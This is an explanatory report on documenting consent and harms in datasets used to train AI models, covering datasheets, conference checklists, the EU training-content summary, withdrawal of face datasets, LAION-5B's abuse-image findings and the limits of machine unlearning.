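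An early version of the questions had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues tried it with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that teams were likely to avoid that section, so they spread its questions among the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with factual ones that don't require a legal judgement.

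Gebru and colleagues completed a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the 2007 collection of faces from news websites. On consent, they wrote that the people pictured hadn't consented, and that the images and captions were already public. On future harms, they wrote: "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public." They were working from other people's publications, so they honestly answered "Unknown" when asked about ethics review and impact analysis. But their answer on harm repeats the argument that public data may be used freely, and leaves out what a face-recognition system could do to the people pictured. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what is in a dataset, and this one gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another.

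Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of language. A data statement adds a description of the speakers or writers, the annotators, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote, including their intended audience. The forum team would have to write that members were addressing other people with depression. A reader needs this information to apply contextual integrity, and the questions in a datasheet don't specifically cover it.

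Detailed descriptions can also expose people, as the codebook for the Harvard Facebook study showed. The forum team should therefore describe the forum's members in broad groups.

Jo and Gebru also recommend the archival practice of recording what curators left out as well as what they added. With such a record, a reader could see that the team had excluded the section for under-18s and ask what else it had considered excluding.

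### What NeurIPS and ACL ask

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, must complete a checklist, answering each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justifying the answer in one or two sentences. The checklist from NeurIPS (2026) mentions consent in the guidelines to a question about whether new datasets, code and models are well documented, rather than in a separate question. These guidelines say that authors should discuss consent from "people whose asset is used". Read literally, this includes a photographer who owns a picture but not a person who appears in it. Other questions cover harms to society, safeguards for scraped datasets, and the licences and terms of service of sources. The questions about risks to participants and ethics review apply only to crowdsourcing and research with human subjects, so someone who scraped a forum could answer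 "N/A" to both.

The 2026 NeurIPS code of ethics is stricter. Under the code, anyone who makes a dataset with real people's data should ask for their explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. The checklist has a question about whether the research follows this code. Answering it carefully requires an author to consider consent, but an author can also write "Yes" without doing so.

NeurIPS already required authors who introduce a dataset in its datasets track to describe it in Croissant, a format that programs can read. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that from this year the description must also cover responsible use. The new fields include limitations, biases, personal or sensitive information, social impact, source datasets, and how people or programs collected and labelled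 the data. NeurIPS may reject papers that leave them out. No field covers consent or withdrawal, although the guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* tells authors to give the legal and ethical basis for including sensitive information and to describe any risk that remains after anonymisation. According to the Open Data Institute, the newest version of Croissant can also record the terms of people's consent in a form that software could enforce, but NeurIPS doesn't require authors to use this feature.

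The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, includes a separate question on consent in ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. Authors must say whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose data they use. The question is in the part for papers that used annotators or human participants, so a team that only scraped text might skip it. The guidelines for another part partly address this. They say that authors who used data without consent should justify the legal basis for doing so, and that authors should discuss the possible harms if a search could trace their data to individual speakers.

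Neither conference treats an unfavourable answer as a reason in itself to reject a paper. An author who expected rejection for admitting that nobody had consented would have a strong reason to be vague. But the policy also means that a truthful "No", with some justification, satisfies the checklist.

### The EU's summary of training content

Since August 2025, companies that place a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content. The forum team would have to publish one only if it released such a model itself. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name the large public datasets they used, describe their crawlers and when they collected data, and say whether they trained on data from users of their own products. For scraped material, developers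 must list the websites in the top 10% by amount of content, though small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000 instead.

The Commission says the summary may help people use their data protection rights, but developers don't have to say whether anyone consented or whether they left out health information. They have to name a third party's private dataset only if its use is publicly known, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. Someone whose photographs reached a model through a data broker would probably learn nothing from the summary, and a blogger with twenty posts probably wouldn't find their blog among the listed websites. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted site, but this is voluntary.

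| Form | Whom the curator asked | Why others weren't asked | Harms | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Yes, with exact wording | No | Yes | Yes |
| NeurIPS checklist | In the guidelines only | Through the code of ethics | Yes | No |
| NeurIPS metadata | No | Partly, for sensitive data | Yes | No |
| ACL checklist | Yes, but in the part on participants | Legal basis only | Yes | No |
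| EU summary | No | No | Only the removal of illegal content | No |

None of the five requires a list of rejected alternatives, so a curator who wants readers to be able to check the whole judgement has to add one.

### Vague and precise answers for the depression forum

In the invented example, 6,000 of the forum's 80,000 members agree to the use of their posts. Suppose that the team removes identifying details and shares the posts with three hospitals. It could describe all this in three sentences:

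> The posts come from a public forum whose users accepted its terms. Risks are minimal because we removed usernames. Users may contact us to request removal.

Each sentence could be true, but a reader can't tell from them that the team asked anyone, how it knows the risks are minimal, or what happens after a removal request. A precise answer on consent would be longer:

> In March 2026 we messaged all 80,000 members to say that we would train a program to find posts by people in danger, and would share the posts with three named hospitals. The full message is in the appendix. Of the members, 6,000 agreed, 2,500 refused and 71,500 did not reply. We used only the posts of those who agreed, and removed passages in which they quoted other members. We left out the section for under-18s. We did not contact the relatives and partners whom members mention, because doing so could have revealed a member's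 illness. We removed those people's names, but some may recognise themselves.

With this answer, readers can see the message, compare the numbers and learn that the team treated silence as refusal. They can also disagree with the decision about relatives, because the team gives its reason.

The answer on harm needs a measurement:

> The most serious harm we foresee is that an employer or relative recognises a member. To test this, we gave an AI agent the redacted posts of 500 members who had volunteered their names. It identified one of them. At that rate, someone with such an agent could identify about 12 of the 6,000 members, but the test was too small to rule out about 60. The volunteers may also be easier or harder to identify than the other members. Insurers could also use the posts to train a program that guesses who is depressed. Our contracts forbid this, but we can't inspect the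 hospitals' computers.

The figure of 60 comes from the small size of the test. If the true rate were about 1%, a test of 500 people would find at most one person about 4% of the time. A team that reported only the one success would make the posts look safer than the evidence showed.

A withdrawal answer should say what the team can't do as well as what it can:

> A member can withdraw at any time through the forum, without giving a reason. We keep a list that links posts to usernames, stored separately from the posts, so that we can find the member's posts. Within 30 days we delete them and the hospitals confirm that they have done the same. The program still reflects withdrawn posts until we retrain it without them, which we do every six months. We can't change results we have already published.

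The team could then add the information that the standard forms leave out:

> We rejected publishing all the posts with usernames removed because too many members could still be identified. We rejected artificial posts because a program trained on them missed most of the people in danger. The project leader, a representative elected by the members, and a privacy officer from another university made the decision. The privacy officer wanted a larger test first.

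The team may find the last sentence uncomfortable to publish, but a hospital can learn from it what to check before accepting the posts. Naming the forum could help members who missed the message learn about the dataset, but it would also make it easier for strangers to match the redacted posts to the originals. The team could leave the name out of the public version and announce the project on the forum.

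Sony's datasheet for FHIBE, its dataset of photographs collected with consent, shows that curators can write real records of this kind. Hutiri and Hoag sign and date it, say which details came from participants and which from annotators, and admit that they can't guarantee anonymity. They also name nine reviewers, but all nine helped create the dataset, so the list doesn't show that anyone independent checked the answers.

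### How completely people fill in the forms

In 2024, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 dataset cards, the pages on which curators describe their datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had something in every recommended section, compared with only 7.9% among datasets that nobody had downloaded. Curators wrote least in the section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about harm would go. It is somewhat reassuring that most users see the more complete cards, but a completed section can still be as vague as the forum team's three sentences.

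Many models have also lacked documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

Research papers have often been no better. Paullada and colleagues describe earlier reviews that found that papers using Twitter data gave few details of how researchers had handled it, and that papers on face datasets seldom explained how annotators had assigned gender and race. The makers of only four of the 27 datasets that Sony's team compared with FHIBE mentioned consent.

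Few developers published the EU's summaries at first. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models after the Commission published the template. The EU's AI Office could start enforcing the duty to publish summaries only in August 2026, when it gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market before August 2025. The count therefore covers only the period before the Office could fine developers, and more may have published since.

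### Whether documentation changes what curators do

The curators of CommonPool wrote in its datasheet that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, and published it anyway. As further precautions, they blurred faces and filtered the images, but they could also have searched a random sample for identity documents before the release, as the auditors did afterwards. They warned users to expect a problem without telling them how large it was, and the warning didn't help the people whose passports were in the dataset, because they had no reason to read the datasheet.

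Filling in a form can change what people write. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), researchers offered NeurIPS authors an AI assistant that commented on their checklist answers. In a survey, 35 respondents described specific changes they had made or planned to make to their papers, though the researchers couldn't show that the assistant had caused the changes. Of the 52 who reported problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. Authors normally complete the checklist when they submit a paper, by which time they have usually collected the data. They can still describe their consent process more clearly, but it is too late to ask people for consent before collecting their data.

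Making the answers public may encourage authors to take more care. ACL conferences have published completed checklists with their papers since 2025, starting with EMNLP. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers hope that authors will think harder about ethical questions when they know others will see the answers. But authors may also write more defensively. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that the information in a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk.

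Documentation can be useful even if it doesn't change the curator's mind, because it helps other people check the work. CommonPool's auditors knew where its images came from and which filters the curators had applied, so they could test the face blurring and look for the kinds of information that nobody had filtered. But the auditors also needed the data. A company that keeps its data private could publish a detailed datasheet that no outsider can verify. Small factual omissions can block an audit too. The researchers who looked for refusals in CommonPool would have gained more from the missing page addresses than from a longer discussion of ethics.

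Organisations can also make release depend on the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. If the organisation checks only that the datasheet exists, curators can meet the requirement whatever they write in it. A stronger rule would require action when curators give particular answers. For example, a curator who thinks the dataset is highly likely to contain sensitive data would have to either search a sample and publish the result or restrict access.

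Rules about release can conflict with what people agreed to. NeurIPS requires authors in its datasets track to make accepted datasets public by the deadline for the final paper, and expects new datasets to remain available for the long term. According to its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS allows restricted access only in exceptional cases, such as sensitive medical data, and the access procedure must be quick and open to a large section of the public. The forum team, which shares its posts with only three hospitals, probably couldn't meet that condition. It could submit a paper about its program to the main conference, where authors may withhold data that isn't central to their contribution. But to publish the posts as a dataset at NeurIPS, it would have to give access to many more people than the forum's members had agreed to.

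## Handling withdrawal, misuse and retraction after release

A curator who releases a dataset to the public can't be sure of withdrawing any of it later. Suppose researchers scrape Jordan's wedding photographs into a public face dataset, and a guest later finds one of them and asks the curator to delete it. The curator can delete the picture from their own copy of the dataset, but by then it may be on thousands of other people's computers.

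### Following one deletion request

To honour a deletion request, the curator first has to find the picture, which is easy only if the dataset records where each one came from. MegaFace, a face dataset made from Flickr pictures, gives every photo a number that leads back to the photographer's account. Reporters used these numbers to find photographers, according to *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a 2019 New York Times article republished by IGPA. Such records also help strangers identify people, so a careful curator would keep them in a separate, private file.

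The curator can then delete the picture completely from their own files and leave it out of later versions. But the original is still on Flickr, where another scraper can collect it. Only Jordan or Flickr can remove it.

Curators can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. Those who know who downloaded the dataset can ask them to delete the picture, as Sony does when someone withdraws from FHIBE, but can't check that they have. If copies circulate as torrents, which users share directly with one another, the curator may not know whom to ask.

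The picture may also be in newer datasets. Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021) lists three that other researchers built from MegaFace between 2017 and 2019, including TinyFace, which is used for recognising faces in low-resolution images such as those from security cameras. Each has its own curators, so the guest would have to find all three datasets and write to the curators of each. If the curators have cropped or relabelled the picture, they may struggle to match it to the original.

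### When a dataset contains only links

Some curators, like those of CommonPool, publish links instead of pictures. Yahoo did this in 2014 with 100 million Flickr photos and videos, partly so that a link would stop working if someone deleted the picture or made it private. This helps only if users of the dataset haven't already downloaded the picture. Researchers at the University of Washington downloaded pictures from Yahoo's list and distributed copies as MegaFace, so deleting a picture from Flickr no longer removed it from every dataset.

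The safeguard also gives control to whoever posted the picture. J., a 15-year-old in Las Vegas, was in MegaFace because his uncle had posted photographs of a family reunion when J. was a toddler, and J. couldn't have deleted them himself.

LAION, the nonprofit that published LAION-5B, relies on the same distinction between links and pictures. In *Questions, answered*, it offers EU citizens a form for removing entries that show their face, though it can't act on old releases that circulate as torrents. It tells people who want an original picture or recording removed that its datasets contain only links, so it has nothing to remove, and that they should contact the website hosting the file. The person who found their medical records in LAION-5B got a similar answer.

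LAION is partly right, because deleting its entry would leave the picture on the web. But a curator can delete an entry far more easily than a patient can find every website that has a copy and persuade its owner to remove it. The patient also has to find out that they are in the dataset. LAION-5B's makers pointed people to a search tool for this, but Hong and colleagues report that the tool's website is no longer accessible, and that strangers could have used the tool to gather information about other people.

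LAION also says that a name in a caption isn't personal data if the picture doesn't show the person. This is a doubtful reading of the GDPR, which lists a name among the details that can identify someone. A curator could take on more of the work by deleting the entry, telling people known to have downloaded the dataset, and passing the request on to the website that hosts the image.

### Removing a record from a trained model

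Nobody can delete the guest's picture from a trained model, because the model doesn't keep its training pictures as separate files. Training on it slightly changed many of the model's internal numbers, and other pictures changed the same numbers. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the picture, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove a record's influence from a model with less computation than full retraining. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one that was never trained on the record. A developer can prepare by splitting the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If the record is in the seventh part, the developer retrains only the seventh model, and the removal is exact. But each model is trained on a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it less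 accurate, and the method saves less computation as removal requests accumulate. After 30 requests spread at random, the chance that a given part needs retraining is 1 − (19/20)^30, or about 79%.

Other methods adjust a finished model so that it does worse on the unwanted record but still does well on everything else. These methods take much less computation, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped outputting it.

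Evaluations published in 2025 give reason to doubt these less computationally demanding methods. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues applied several of them to language models, then rounded the models' internal numbers, a routine way to save memory. With methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits. The methods had changed the numbers so little that rounding largely reversed the change. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues planted corrupted examples in training data and tried to remove their effects by unlearning. The methods failed even with a fairly large amount of computation.

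Neither test measured the influence of one ordinary picture among millions, which may be too small to detect. A developer can reasonably promise to leave the guest's picture out of the next model and to block outputs that reproduce it, but shouldn't describe an unlearned model as one that was never trained on the picture. Anyone who downloaded the old model still has it.

Regulators can require a company to delete an entire model, which goes further than unlearning. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

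### Face datasets after their withdrawal

In March 2014, Duke University researchers recorded thousands of students walking around campus, and many of the students may not have known, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The recordings became DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across cameras. The researchers departed from the ethics board's guidelines by filming outdoors and by releasing the data without protections.

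Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million images of 100,000 people. It was meant to show celebrities, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that it also included people who just have to maintain an online presence. After Harvey and the Financial Times drew attention to MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, their creators withdrew both datasets in 2019. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised. Microsoft removed its dataset quietly (Roberts, 2019, *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*) and told the press that the research challenge was over. The University of Washington gave a similar reason when it stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020.

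*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined what such withdrawals achieve by analysing 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from them. It didn't cover MegaFace.

| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | On two public sites | None found |
| Derived datasets still offering the images | 5 | 2 |
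| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is typical, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 370 times in papers published the year after the withdrawals. Although DukeMTMC's original files seemed to have disappeared, researchers kept using its data, mostly through derived datasets. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had earlier counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC's data after its removal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets.

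Some of these studies had probably begun before the withdrawals. Other researchers may not have known that anything was wrong, since neither dataset's official page had a notice to stop using the data. Taking down the pages also removed the official copies of the licences, including the MS-Celeb-1M licence, which forbade redistribution. A curator who withdraws a dataset should therefore keep a page online with the reason for the withdrawal, a notice not to use the data and a list of derived datasets.

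Derived datasets can also create new harms. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets, including 35 datasets and six types of trained model. Twenty-one of the derivatives made new applications possible, and seven added labels such as gender, race or attractiveness. For example, DukeMTMC-ReID contains cropped pictures for recognising the same person on different cameras, a task with obvious uses in surveillance. Researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID much more than the original dataset.

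These figures are several years old, but MS-Celeb-1M was still in indirect use in 2025, through two of the face-recognition programs that Sony tested.

A dataset can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. On one Labeled Faces in the Wild test, the best program was right 84.5% of the time in 2010 and 99.9% by 2021. Three of the 38 results on the dataset's website from before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, twelve years after the dataset's release, its curators added a warning against using it to judge commercial products. Peng and colleagues conclude that curators should keep reviewing how people use a dataset, and that conferences and users should share the responsibility. They acknowledge that this adds to the burden on curators, whose work already gets little credit.

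### LAION-5B and its copies

LAION-5B was a list of 5.85 billion links to images, with captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the images with those of known abuse images, and used other programs to look for abuse images that were not already known. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, the search found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

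LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said the GDPR required the immediate deletion of the abuse data. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from the press only a day before the report came out. Auditors should normally warn a curator earlier, so that the curator can act before publicity leads people to look for the material. But 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their datasets might include such images.

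Over the following months, LAION checked its links against 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and against hashes from Thiel. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links. It also removed links from a Human Rights Watch list of 399 pictures that might reveal private information about children. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. Users must state their affiliation and agree to use the dataset for research.

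LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of links to abuse images. But the figure covers only images the organisations already knew about. LAION also matched images by hashes that change completely if someone resizes or edits a picture, so altered copies could have gone undetected. The new version excludes the links LAION could identify, but it may still contain others.

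Publishing a cleaned list of image links reveals which links were removed, because anyone can compare it with the old list. If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, the comparison would have produced a list of them. LAION therefore removed about 65 million links, most of them harmless or merely suspicious. People with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new list without learning which links led to abuse.

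LAION urged users to do so but can't make them. It had published links, from which each user built a separate collection of images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that such datasets are hard to clean or stop when no central organisation hosts the data. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, but cleaning one list doesn't automatically clean the other.

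The models also remained available. When Re-LAION-5B came out, Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway had removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face the day before, saying that nobody was actively maintaining it. But when the user aki0327 asked about the missing page in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, someone replied with the address of an identical copy. Partnership on AI (2024) reported in November that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate such images in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse.

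It is unclear how much the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed to models' ability to generate new ones. Thiel's report says they probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children. A model might therefore still be able to generate new abuse images even if every such image were removed from its training data or perfectly unlearned.

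### The AiLECS Lab's system for ongoing consent

The AiLECS Lab, a collaboration between Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, is trying to help police find abuse images among seized files. According to *The perpetual twilight of records* (Rolan and Lewis, 2024), its researchers wanted to avoid training a detector on abuse images, partly because the victims never agreed to that use. They plan to combine a program that detects sexual content with one that detects children. To train the second program, their project My Pictures Matter asks adults for ordinary photographs of themselves as children, so the people pictured, rather than their parents, can decide whether to give permission.

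The lab's records system, VALID, stores a separate consent decision for each photograph, so contributors can withdraw one picture and leave the rest. It also keeps a history of changes. One contributor withdrew a picture after realising that another person in it hadn't consented, and the lab deleted that picture and kept the others. This shows that deletion works in the lab's own collection, but not whether it works in a released dataset or a trained model.

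The lab intends to give researchers fixed editions of this changing collection rather than direct access to it, so that they can repeat one another's experiments. It says that nobody should use an edition forever without renewed consent. This is a good compromise, because contributors need to be able to leave and researchers need data that stays the same for a while.

The lab collects only an email address from each contributor, which protects their privacy but means it may lose touch with them. The lab could omit people it can no longer contact from the next edition. It also has to trust contributors who say that others in a picture have agreed. Some people may distrust the lab because the police are involved, so its terms exclude face recognition and operational police use.

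### What each form of control can enforce

| Control | What the curator can enforce | What depends on users |
|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Refusing someone before they get a copy | What approved users do with it |
| Use restrictions | Action against a breach that the curator discovers | Obeying them when nobody is watching |
| Records of downloaders | Contacting those who gave real details | Saying who else has received a copy |
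| Versioning | Leaving withdrawn records out of the current version | Deleting older versions |
| Expiry date | Treating any later use as a breach | Deleting the data on time |

Gated access protects people only if someone examines the applications. MegaFace's users had to promise to use it for noncommercial research and education, but the New York Times got access within a minute of asking in 2019. The university's records of who had asked for the data were more useful. A reporter obtained them under freedom-of-information law, and Harvey found requests from Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of Clearview AI among thousands of others. A curator with such a list can at least tell everyone on it about a withdrawal.

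Restrictions on use often aren't carried over when someone passes on a dataset or trains a model on it. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only noncommercial research, but 18 of the 21 code repositories offering models trained on it used licences that allowed commercial use. Peng and colleagues recommend that curators state in the licence whether it covers trained models, and that people ask the curator's permission before making a derived dataset unless the curator has approved that type in advance.

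Versioning and expiry dates take little effort, but they work best when the curator knows who downloaded the dataset. New versions can expose people who withdraw, because anyone with the old version can see whose pictures are missing. A curator with 2,000 participants can't hide one person's withdrawal the way LAION could hide a few thousand links among 65 million. Replacing several people at once, on a fixed schedule, would make it harder to tell who asked to leave.

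Journals and conferences can enforce rules on researchers whom the curator can't reach. They can require authors to name their datasets and show that none has been retracted. At present, even identifying a paper's dataset can be difficult, and Peng and colleagues couldn't do so in 42 of 446 cases. *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that Scientific Reports has already retracted three papers based on data of doubtful origin. Publishers have less influence over companies that never publish their research.

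A curator can prevent copying only by keeping the data and letting approved researchers run their programs on the curator's computers. This suits the depression forum data better than a collection of billions of images, which would be very expensive to host.

All these controls make a dataset harder to study. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION's earlier dataset LAION-400M, argues that closing a dataset after such an audit is often a step backwards, because the underlying problems remain and researchers can no longer examine them. LAION makes a similar case for open datasets. Thiel's audit and the CommonPool audit both depended on public access to the data.

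But for pictures of identifiable people, restricting access to auditors who apply would meet much of this objection, provided that an independent committee reviews the applications. The curator then couldn't turn away critics. After a withdrawal, the committee could keep a sealed copy for further audits, excluding any material that is illegal to hold. Open access is easier to defend for photographs of bicycles with any faces reliably removed, because few people would need to ask for a photograph to be withdrawn.
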